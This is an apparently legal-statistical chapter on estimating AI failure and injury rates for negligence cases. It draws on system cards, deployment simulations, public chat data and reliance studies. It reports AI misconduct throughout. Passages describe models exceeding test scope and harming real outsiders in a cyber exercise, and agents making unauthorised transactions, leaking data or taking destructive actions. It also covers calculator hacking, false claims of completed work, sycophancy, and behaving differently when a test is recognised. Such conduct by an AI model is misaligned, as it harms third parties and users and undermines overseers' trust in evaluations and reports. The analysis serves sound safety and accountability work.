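The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on hacking exercises with live internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a Wilson interval of about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

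The 21% rate comes from hard hacking exercises with the safeguards off, so it is almost no guide to how often Claude would do this for an ordinary customer. It is much stronger evidence of foreseeability. After the institute published its report on 4 August 2026, a developer that gave a similar model the same freedom could hardly claim that harm to outsiders was unimaginable.

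## How rates change with the prompt, the model and the task

A chatbot's failure rate in deployment is an average over everything people do with it. A plaintiff used one version of the model for one purpose, and the failure rate for that use may be far from the average.

### The average and its parts

If the uses of a system fall into k kinds, the overall rate is

overall rate = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + … + sₖ × rₖ

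where s is a kind's share of all uses and r is the failure rate for that kind. The shares add up to 1. Statisticians call this a mixture. The earlier formula for impossible tasks was a mixture of two kinds.

In Anthropic's study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, relationships made up 12% of the conversations, and Claude was sycophantic in 25% of those. Their contribution to the overall rate was

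0.12 × 25% = 3 percentage points

The overall rate was 9%, so conversations about relationships, an eighth of the total, accounted for a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate across the other 88% of conversations was about 6.8%. Someone asking about a relationship was therefore more than three and a half times as likely to get a sycophantic conversation as someone asking about anything else. The 38% rate for spirituality was more than four times the overall rate.

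The rate for a plaintiff's own kind of use may thus be several times the published one. It may also be lower, and a plaintiff who had asked about a mortgage would probably do better to quote the 9%.

Combining two such comparisons is riskier. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back, so a plaintiff who had argued with Claude about a relationship might double the 25% to 50%. But the 25% already includes conversations with pushback, and the effect of pushback may differ by subject. Anthropic suggests that pushback helps explain the high rate for relationships, where it occurred in 21% of conversations. If relationship conversations had differed from others only in that respect, their rate would have been about 11%:

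0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 10.9%

Unless pushback has a much stronger effect when the subject is relationships, most of the difference must have another cause. One could be that Claude is usually given only one side of the relationship.

A defendant can object that the plaintiff picked the category after seeing the results, since among 50 narrow categories, a few will have high rates by chance. The objection is weak for conversations about relationships, because the study had about 4,500 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. It is stronger for a category that an expert invented for the lawsuit. Categories that the developer could have recognised in advance, such as the subject of the conversation, are least open to this objection.

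The overall rate can also change while the model stays the same. If the share of guidance conversations about relationships grew from 12% to 24%, and the rate for each kind of conversation did not change, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%. A company that built a relationship-advice app on the same model should expect a rate closer to 25%.

### Difficult prompts and ordinary traffic

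Tests are also mixtures of prompts, but the researchers choose the shares. OpenAI regularly tests its models on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Williams and colleagues published this test's results beside the rates for the same categories in ChatGPT traffic, so readers can see how much the two differ.

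The categories concern prohibited content, such as harassment, and not hallucination, sycophancy, reward hacking or deception. They are useful here because both rates exist for the same model. These are the figures for GPT-5.4:

| Prohibited content | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 replies | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
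| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | about 280 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | about 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

No single divisor converts the test rate into the rate in use. An expert who divided every test result by 330, the correct divisor for harassment, would understate the rate for sexual content by a factor of more than five and overstate the rate for graphic violence by a factor of nearly four. The order of the categories can also change. Self-harm failures appeared in the test and extremism failures did not, but extremism failures were slightly more common than self-harm failures in use.

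The last column shows how rare the difficult prompts must be. Suppose a share d of real prompts is as hard as those in the harassment test. Those prompts alone would produce failures in d × 21.0% of all replies. Only 0.0634% of replies in actual use were failures, so d can be at most about 0.3%, or one prompt in 330. Some of the gap between the two rates may arise because OpenAI runs tests of this kind without the safeguards that surround the model in its products.

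This matters when a business has an unusual set of users. On a gaming forum where users ask a chatbot to insult their opponents, perhaps one prompt in ten would be as hard as those in the test. The harassment rate would then be at least 2.1%, more than 30 times the rate in ChatGPT. The forum's operator could not reasonably rely on the ChatGPT figure, and the test result would be a better guide.

A defendant cannot use a zero in the table to prove that a failure is absent. GPT-5.4 produced no extremist content in the test, but its rate in the sample of real traffic was 4.6 per 100,000, which implies that graders flagged about 32 replies. The same calculation gives about 80 for non-violent wrongdoing. A test built from old failures can easily miss new ones. A small random sample of traffic can miss failures too, since at 4.6 per 100,000 only one is expected in about 22,000 replies.

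### Instructions and kinds of task

The developer or the business using the model writes part of the prompt as standing instructions. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and ask the user for approval, such as before a purchase. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports how two models did with and without this policy in simulated workplaces. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

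| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths but made much less difference to data leaks. It made little difference overall with Astra. An expert who wants to show that an instruction would have prevented an injury therefore needs a result for the same model and the same kind of harm.

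OpenAI's own products use the policy by default. A business that builds an agent through the API can write its own policy, and if it leaves OpenAI's out, its agent's rate may be closer to the figures without a policy. Some instructions can also make a model's behavior worse. The GPT-5.6 card reports that Sol, working as a coding agent, went beyond what users had intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, and that system prompts stressing persistence could make this more pronounced. A company that gave its agent such a prompt would have helped to create the risk.

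The overall figure of 18.8% depends on how many tasks of each kind OpenAI put in the test. The row for transactions is more relevant to a company whose agent mostly pays invoices, and the row for destructive actions is more relevant to one whose agent tidies up old files. Both rows come from tasks designed to be tricky, so they are better for comparing setups than for estimating how often either company's agent would fail.

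### From one version to the next

Rates for the same failure can rise and fall sharply from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues measured hateful content under four successive models. The 95% Wilson intervals below are calculated from the approximate sample sizes.

| Model | Traffic sampled | Hate in use, per 100,000 replies | Interval | Hate on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
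| GPT-5 | August to November 2025 | 11.4 | 8–17 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | November to December 2025 | 38.0 | 30–48 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 to January 2026 | 17.8 | 13–25 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 39.0 | 35–44 | 5.7% |

The rate in use more than tripled, halved and then doubled, all within eight months. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such large changes.

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on difficult prompts halved while the rate in use more than tripled. The test rate went from about 1,030 times the rate in use to about 150 times, so a conversion factor from one model would have been badly wrong for another, even for the same kind of content. The test was also a poor predictor of whether failures would become more or less common in this period. In 13 cases, a rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the test result moved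 in the same direction in seven. Three of the other six cases were for extremism, where the test result stayed at zero throughout.

Comparing versions also requires the test to stay the same. In the card it published with GPT-5.1 Thinking in November 2025, OpenAI reported that the model failed 14.0% of the time on difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported failure rates of 1.0% for the same model and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing Sol's rate with GPT-5.1's original rate would suggest that failures had fallen by about 90%, but the July figures alone suggest no improvement. OpenAI explains that its policies, graders and test data change over time, and that older scores missing from the new table are generally not comparable.

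The table for hate can't simply be extended to the newer models either, because by July OpenAI had merged its tests for hate and harassment into one. OpenAI forecast that, in real use, about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate its harassment policy. Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had changed its forecasting method significantly in the meantime, so the two numbers do not show a sevenfold fall.

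### Changes under an unchanged name

A product's failure rate can also change while its name stays the same. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI gives results for two versions of GPT-5 Instant, dated 15 August and 3 October 2025. On difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the August version gave an unacceptable reply 74.9% of the time and the October version 5.6%. GPT-5.1 Instant, the next named model, failed 11.7% of the time. People who used GPT-5 Instant in September may well have faced a very different risk from those who used it in late October.

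Williams and colleagues report that the rate of a typical failure in ChatGPT traffic often varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model arrived. The reverse was true above the 75th percentile, meaning that the largest changes tended to come with new models. A failure is therefore most likely to become much more common when a new model is released.

Some of the variation under a single model may be noise. The study sampled about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's 14 weeks in use, or about 14,000 a week if the sample was spread evenly. At 11.4 per 100,000, a typical week's sample would have contained one or two hateful replies, so the weekly rate could double or fall to zero by chance. The variation is more informative for common failures, such as false claims to have finished a task.

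These changes make it harder to determine what a defendant knew and when. Suppose a plaintiff sues over a hateful reply from GPT-5.4 and wants to show what OpenAI should have expected when it released the model in March 2026. The rate of 39.0 per 100,000 describes what happened after the release. The previous model's rate was 17.8, and the one before that had reached 38.0. A reasonable developer with those two earlier figures would not have counted on the rate staying at 17.8, because it would have known that a new version could double it.

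However, a developer may not have had the figures when it released a model. Williams and colleagues studied the first three models retrospectively, and OpenAI added its mental-health test after releasing GPT-5, so neither set of figures shows what the company knew at release. In discovery, a plaintiff should ask when the developer first ran the grader as well as which weeks the data cover.

A developer's conduct may need to be judged at each update as well as at release. Each time a developer changes a system prompt or updates a model under the same name, it makes a new decision, with whatever it has learned since the last one. OpenAI made such a decision when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. A defendant can cite a low failure rate at launch to defend the launch, but not to defend an update six months later if its own monitoring had by then shown that the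 rate had risen.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes it harder to infer a failure rate in real use from a test, even when the test uses the right prompts and model. Williams and colleagues gave a fresh instance of GPT-5.2 full records of tasks and conversations that GPT-5.2 had carried out, and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. The tests included mathematics, coding and attempts to provoke deception. The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests were often ones in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

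These figures show that a model can tell when it is being tested if someone asks, but not that it thinks about the question while working. On SWE-Bench, a well-known coding test, the detector recognised every run as a test, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned being in a test of its alignment. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming and in 0.018% of real conversations. The 26.8% is also an average over tests with very different rates. One test, about sabotaging safety research, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.7%, while eight of the other 14 tests produced no such remarks.

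The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, which would make the test rate too low. This fits peralice's finding that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less in one honeypot when the prompt disclosed the test. OpenAI points out in the Astra card that a model may also act carelessly because it believes it is in a toy environment where nothing real is at stake, which would make the test rate too high.

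The mixture formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test:

test rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

Suppose a model fails in 2% of test runs and is aware that it is being tested in 50% of all runs. Its failure rate when unaware could be anywhere from zero, if all the failures came from aware runs, to 4%, if none did. This range widens quickly as the share of aware runs rises, and if the model is aware in every run, the test gives no direct information about its unaware behaviour.

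A current model could realistically recognise that it is being tested in 50% of samples. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed this awareness in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. At the next setting down, Astra did so in 41.1% and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. Astra's true share may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Researchers can check whether test awareness explains a result by excluding the runs in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better result. The check is limited because excluding those runs also changes the mix of tasks.

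The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 12% of runs, but it is unknown whether this rate overstates or understates the risk in real use. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly recognises as fake, a defendant could fairly argue that the 12% overstates the risk. However, the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model that mistakes a real company for part of a test can do real damage, so a plaintiff could argue that carelessness in apparent simulations is itself a foreseeable danger.

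## Estimating the deployment rate before release

When a developer releases a model, nobody has measured its deployment rate, because the public hasn't used it yet. Negligence law concerns what the developer could have known at that point. Elicited tests predict this rate poorly, so OpenAI also uses deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model continues real conversations and a grader counts its failures.

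### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of failure.
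4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of failure and apply it to the simulated replies. The share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same prompts to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a tenant asked GPT-5.2 about a deposit and then told it to look up the local law. The simulation keeps the conversation up to that request, and GPT-5.4 answers in place of GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.4 invents a search result, that counts as one failure. The developer has to finalize the grading prompts in advance so that it can't adjust them later to make the forecast look accurate.

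Models rarely label these simulated conversations as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations.

The method simulates only one reply in each conversation, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But that result may not apply to ordinary sycophancy, because none of the 20 categories covers it and it often builds up as a model continues from its own earlier praise.

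### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the actual rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with forecasts from the simulation and with predictions from OpenAI's difficult prompts, which cover only prohibited content. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts only seven. The simulation's one mistake was to predict a fall in sexual content from GPT-5.2, when the actual rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

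Without the three extremism cases, where the difficult prompts never produced a failure, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, both little better than guessing.

The forecasts were also roughly the right size. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

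That correlation is high largely because some kinds of failure are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecasts and the actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts instead would have given about 0.87.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
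|---|---|---|---|
| False reports about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| False claims to have finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple. It predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, which it underestimated by a factor of 21.

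Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two. All five were too low, so a developer that relied on them would have underestimated the risk, though five cases are too few to establish a rule.

The researchers had also registered a test of whether the simulation was more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They scored each method by the probability it had given to the actual counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally accurate, the simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

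The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore most useful for spotting large changes, though on release day the developer doesn't know which forecasts of a large change are right.

### Which forecasts existed on release day

OpenAI registered its original forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and, on 20 April, registered the new forecasts shown in the table. Nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the next day. The researchers later corrected two errors in the data behind the comparisons. The table below gives the p-values at each stage, where a low value is evidence that the simulation was the better method.

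| Forecasts | Against assuming no change | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts can show what OpenAI expected on release day, and they were not significantly better than either alternative. The April forecasts are still a fair test of the method because the team had not seen the outcomes. They suggest what a developer with a better simulation could have predicted, but don't prove that OpenAI had one in March. A plaintiff suing over a false report about a tool, for example, should ask in discovery for the March forecast for that category.

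### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product accurately. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect reproduction of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the simulation was off mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

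A developer can look for this problem before release by simulating the current model, whose real rates it already knows. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the actual 63.4. But the same adjustment would have worsened the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing.

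Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and outside services, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses. In one experiment, a judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what would be expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

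The simulations for GPT-6 Astra were a little less convincing. OpenAI reports that a judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, although that traffic came from a mix of models.

### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has published forecasts with several models, but it has not always been able to check them. In April 2026, it estimated that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would violate its harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. It called the method experimental. By July, it had changed the simulation too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with what happened, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

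The change of method probably also explains most of the apparent drop in the harassment rate from 56 per 100,000 to the 8.6 forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment. A forecast of the change between two models is more trustworthy than a forecast of either model's rate if the developer simulated both the same way.

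OpenAI also forecast that disallowed sexual content would increase by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It released the model after concluding that the rate was still low and met its safety standard. A plaintiff could use the forecast as evidence that the company expected an increase, although accepting it may have been reasonable.

The three other significant changes OpenAI identified were decreases in poor responses about mental health, concealed uncertainty and false claims to have finished a task. It used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. If it tested about 20 categories, as in the earlier study, about two would appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

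The Astra card's forecasts for the GPT-6 models come from the Codex replays described earlier. In an appendix added in late September, OpenAI gives a similar forecast for GPT-6 Sol, which received 42 severe flags in 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But these forecasts cover only use inside the company, so someone injured by a ChatGPT reply would have to ask in discovery whether OpenAI had also forecast failures in ChatGPT.

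### What outsiders can estimate

An injured person's expert normally has no access to the developer's logs. WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, may be a partial substitute. The users received free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their conversations.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent private data. When two models were compared using the WildChat estimates, the one with the lower estimated failure rate also had the lower actual rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

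An expert shouldn't treat the average error as a margin of error. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the WildChat estimate is 20 failures per 100,000, an error of average size would put the real rate at about 8 or 49, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 220.

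The errors were largest for the failures that matter most in this kind of litigation. Sheahan and Carroll identify six categories connected with agents and tools, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, and false reports about tools and completed work. They say the errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across eight categories that include these six. The 37-fold figure may reflect a few very small counts, so an expert should find out how they calculated it before quoting it.

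An outside expert would probably do worse than OpenAI did with the same data. OpenAI ran the conversations through its full product safeguards, while an expert using the API may get a different system. The error for concealed uncertainty also roughly tripled without the model's reasoning. The WildChat conversations are dated and simple. About two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

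Testing a model with WildChat conversations gives better evidence that a failure occurs than of how often it occurs. In GPT-5.1, such testing revealed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the rate in deployment. This weakens the argument that a small company without its own logs had no way to look for such a failure. A plaintiff still needs the developer's data to establish a precise rate, and a WildChat result may help justify asking for it.

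Outsiders can also use the same conversations to compare products from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 decide which replies were misaligned. A plaintiff could use such a comparison to argue that a safer design was feasible. GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may favour the company's models. They got almost the same ranking when o3 assessed the replies instead, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

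### When a simulation finds no failures

The upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n clean test runs applies to simulations too. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

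The simulation of Astra on 54,218 Codex tasks produced no flags at severity 4, the level for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks, assuming the monitor would have caught every case. If it would have caught only half, the limit would be about one in 9,000.

The trials also have to be independent. OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could manipulate dots, its always-on agents built on Astra. It simulated 100 inboxes with 166 malicious emails each, and none of the attacks succeeded. If all 16,600 attacks were independent, the success rate would be below about one in 5,500. But if success depended mainly on how each inbox was set up, there would effectively be only 100 trials, and as many as 3% of inboxes could be vulnerable.

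The rule also implies that a developer needs about 3/p trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a rare failure, where p is the failure's probability per trial. For a failure that occurs in one reply in a million, that is about three million replies.

### Finding unknown failures

Recognising a new kind of failure usually takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would always find a new kind of misaligned behaviour if it appeared at least ten times. They calculated that the behaviour would have to occur in 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000, to appear that often in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4.

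At that rate, the expected number of cases is

700,000 / 35,000 = 20

When 20 cases are expected, the chance of getting fewer than ten is about 0.5%. The researchers allowed for up to ten unknown kinds of failure, so the chance of missing at least one kind this common was at most 5%. The audit found no new kinds.

The result depends on the assumption about the audit, and little evidence supports that assumption. The researchers' only example is calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, a relatively common behavior that they already knew about when they tested the audit.

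The threshold also comes from data collected after release. A simulation of 200,000 replies would have a threshold of about one in 10,000 by the same method. Suppose a new model had an unknown failure as common as GPT-5.4's reinforcement of delusional beliefs, at 5.2 per 100,000. The simulation would produce about ten cases on average, with a 41% chance of producing fewer than the ten the audit is assumed to need. A developer could therefore run a careful simulation and still miss a serious failure that affected thousands of people.

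### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Tests designed to provoke a failure can produce it even when it is too rare to appear in a simulation. Williams and colleagues tried to convert the results of OpenAI's difficult prompts into rates in use. For each kind of prohibited content, they used three earlier models to fit the equation

log(rate in use) = α × log(test rate) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's test result into the equation to estimate its rate in use. Because α and β differ by category, the estimate doesn't depend on one divisor working for every kind of failure. But the two unknowns are fitted to only three models, so one unusual result can change the estimate a lot.

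In seven of the nine categories, the estimate was within a factor of about two of the actual rate. For harassment, for example, the estimate was 47.6 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 63.4. The other two estimates were much too low. The estimate for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7 and the actual rate was 11.4, while the estimate for extremism was 0.1 and the actual rate was 4.6. The method did worst in these two categories because GPT-5.4 had produced no failures on the difficult prompts in either, which is likely to happen often when failures are very rare.

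Williams and colleagues suggest another method, stratified sampling, which they have not yet tested. The developer deliberately samples more of the conversations in which a failure is likely, and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 shows signs of delusion. The developer replays 20,000 of these and finds ten dangerous replies, a rate of 0.05%. If such replies never occur in other conversations, the overall rate is

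0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005, or one in two million

A random sample of 20,000 conversations would almost certainly have contained no cases.

The weak point is the assumption that the failure hardly ever occurs in conversations without signs of delusion. If the developer also replayed 180,000 of those conversations and found no failures, then under the rule of three, the rate among them could still be as high as one in 60,000, more than 30 times the overall estimate. A defendant who relies on the figure of one in two million should have to justify that assumption.

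## From a failure rate to a chance of injury

A wrong answer from a chatbot injures nobody until someone acts on it. A customer who hears that the pharmacy closes at nine has to believe it, arrive to find the doors locked and suffer from going without the medicine. The chance of injury per use is therefore the product of three probabilities:

chance of injury = chance of failure × chance of reliance after a failure × chance of harm after reliance

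Researchers have measured the first in detail for some failures. One good trial and several surveys give some evidence about the second, though none of them isolates reliance on bad advice. Estimates of the third are still mostly guesses.

### How often people act on the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. Even when a grader rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% followed it.

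The trial also measured how often the system produced potentially harmful replies, the first step toward any injury. An automated grader screened every reply, and the system replaced those the grader flagged as harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one. The rate per person is about eleven times the rate per reply because each person received many replies.

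The trial screened out harmful replies, so the 75.6% describes only advice that had passed a safety check. People may recognise some bad advice and ignore it, but participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and bad advice can be surprising. The figure is also self-reported, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed advice from a chat about hobbies.

A plaintiff's expert may be tempted to multiply these figures anyway. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) repeats OpenAI's statement that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. That would give

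230 million × 0.0096 × 0.756 ≈ 1.7 million

people a week who follow potentially harmful advice. A defendant could easily discredit this number. The trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, covered careers and relationships as well as health, and never tested whether people follow harmful replies.

Surveys show that some people make medical decisions based on a chatbot's advice. In *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, 285 of 2,460 adults (11.6%) had put off or cancelled health care because of such advice. Only 1,525 had used AI for health advice, so the share among users was about 19%. *Generative AI use before medical visits* reports a social-media survey in Poland in which 27.7% of people who had consulted AI before seeing a doctor had skipped a visit because the AI suggested they didn't need one. Of the 880 respondents who used AI for health questions,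 56 (about 6%) had stopped taking a medicine without asking a doctor.

Some of this advice was presumably right. Someone who stays at home with a cold has relied on the chatbot and lost nothing.

Reliance may also grow with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who had spent a week asking a chatbot for advice were more comfortable asking it than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. People who are comfortable asking for advice may not act on it, but a rate of reliance measured after one conversation may be too low for someone who uses the product every day.

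### How often reliance causes injury

There is little evidence on how often AI systems' errors lead to injury. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, found many studies of the accuracy of chatbots' answers but none that proves how often wrong answers lead to complications, hospital stays or deaths.

Self-reports are a poor way to measure how often wrong advice injures people. In *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, 12 of about 475 people (2.5%) reported severe side effects after following health advice. More than half of the participants had not tried any medication, so the share among the rest was about 6%. Neither percentage shows that the advice was wrong, because correctly chosen medicines also have side effects.

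The closest thing to a count of injuries comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 covering 215,712 mental health patients. They identified 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, according to the clinical notes. In 18 cases the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and in three it seemed to have set off symptoms in someone previously healthy. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. The count may also be much too low, because it could include only patients whose chatbot use someone had written down.

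A count of injuries also needs a comparison group. In the British trial, about 6% to 8% of participants scored measurably worse on short depression and anxiety questionnaires by the follow-up. The share was similar in every group, including the people who had talked about hobbies. An expert who blamed the personal advice for all these cases would be counting people who would probably have got worse without it.

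### One user's risk and the total

Anyone who puts a number on the whole chain therefore has to assume part of it. Suppose that 6 replies in 100,000 are dangerously wrong, that half of the people who receive one act on it, and that one in 1,000 of those suffers an injury:

0.00006 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00000003

That is 3 in 100 million per turn. All three inputs are assumed, so the results below are illustrations, not estimates for any product.

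The chance of no injury in n turns is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of injury per turn, so the chance that a user suffers at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For someone with 10,000 turns, which is about 27 a day for a year, this comes to 0.03%, or one in 3,300.

The expected number of injuries across all uses is

N × p

where N is the exposure, here the total number of turns. Ten billion turns would produce about 300 injuries. The two results describe the same risk, since a million people with 10,000 turns each account for 10 billion turns, and 0.03% of a million is 300. The chance that nobody at all gets hurt is practically zero.

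The total is only as reliable as the least reliable estimate used to calculate it. If one in 10,000 people who acted on a dangerous reply were injured, instead of one in 1,000, the expected number of injuries would be 30; at one in 100, it would be 3,000. Because there is so little evidence about this injury rate, an expert should give the range.

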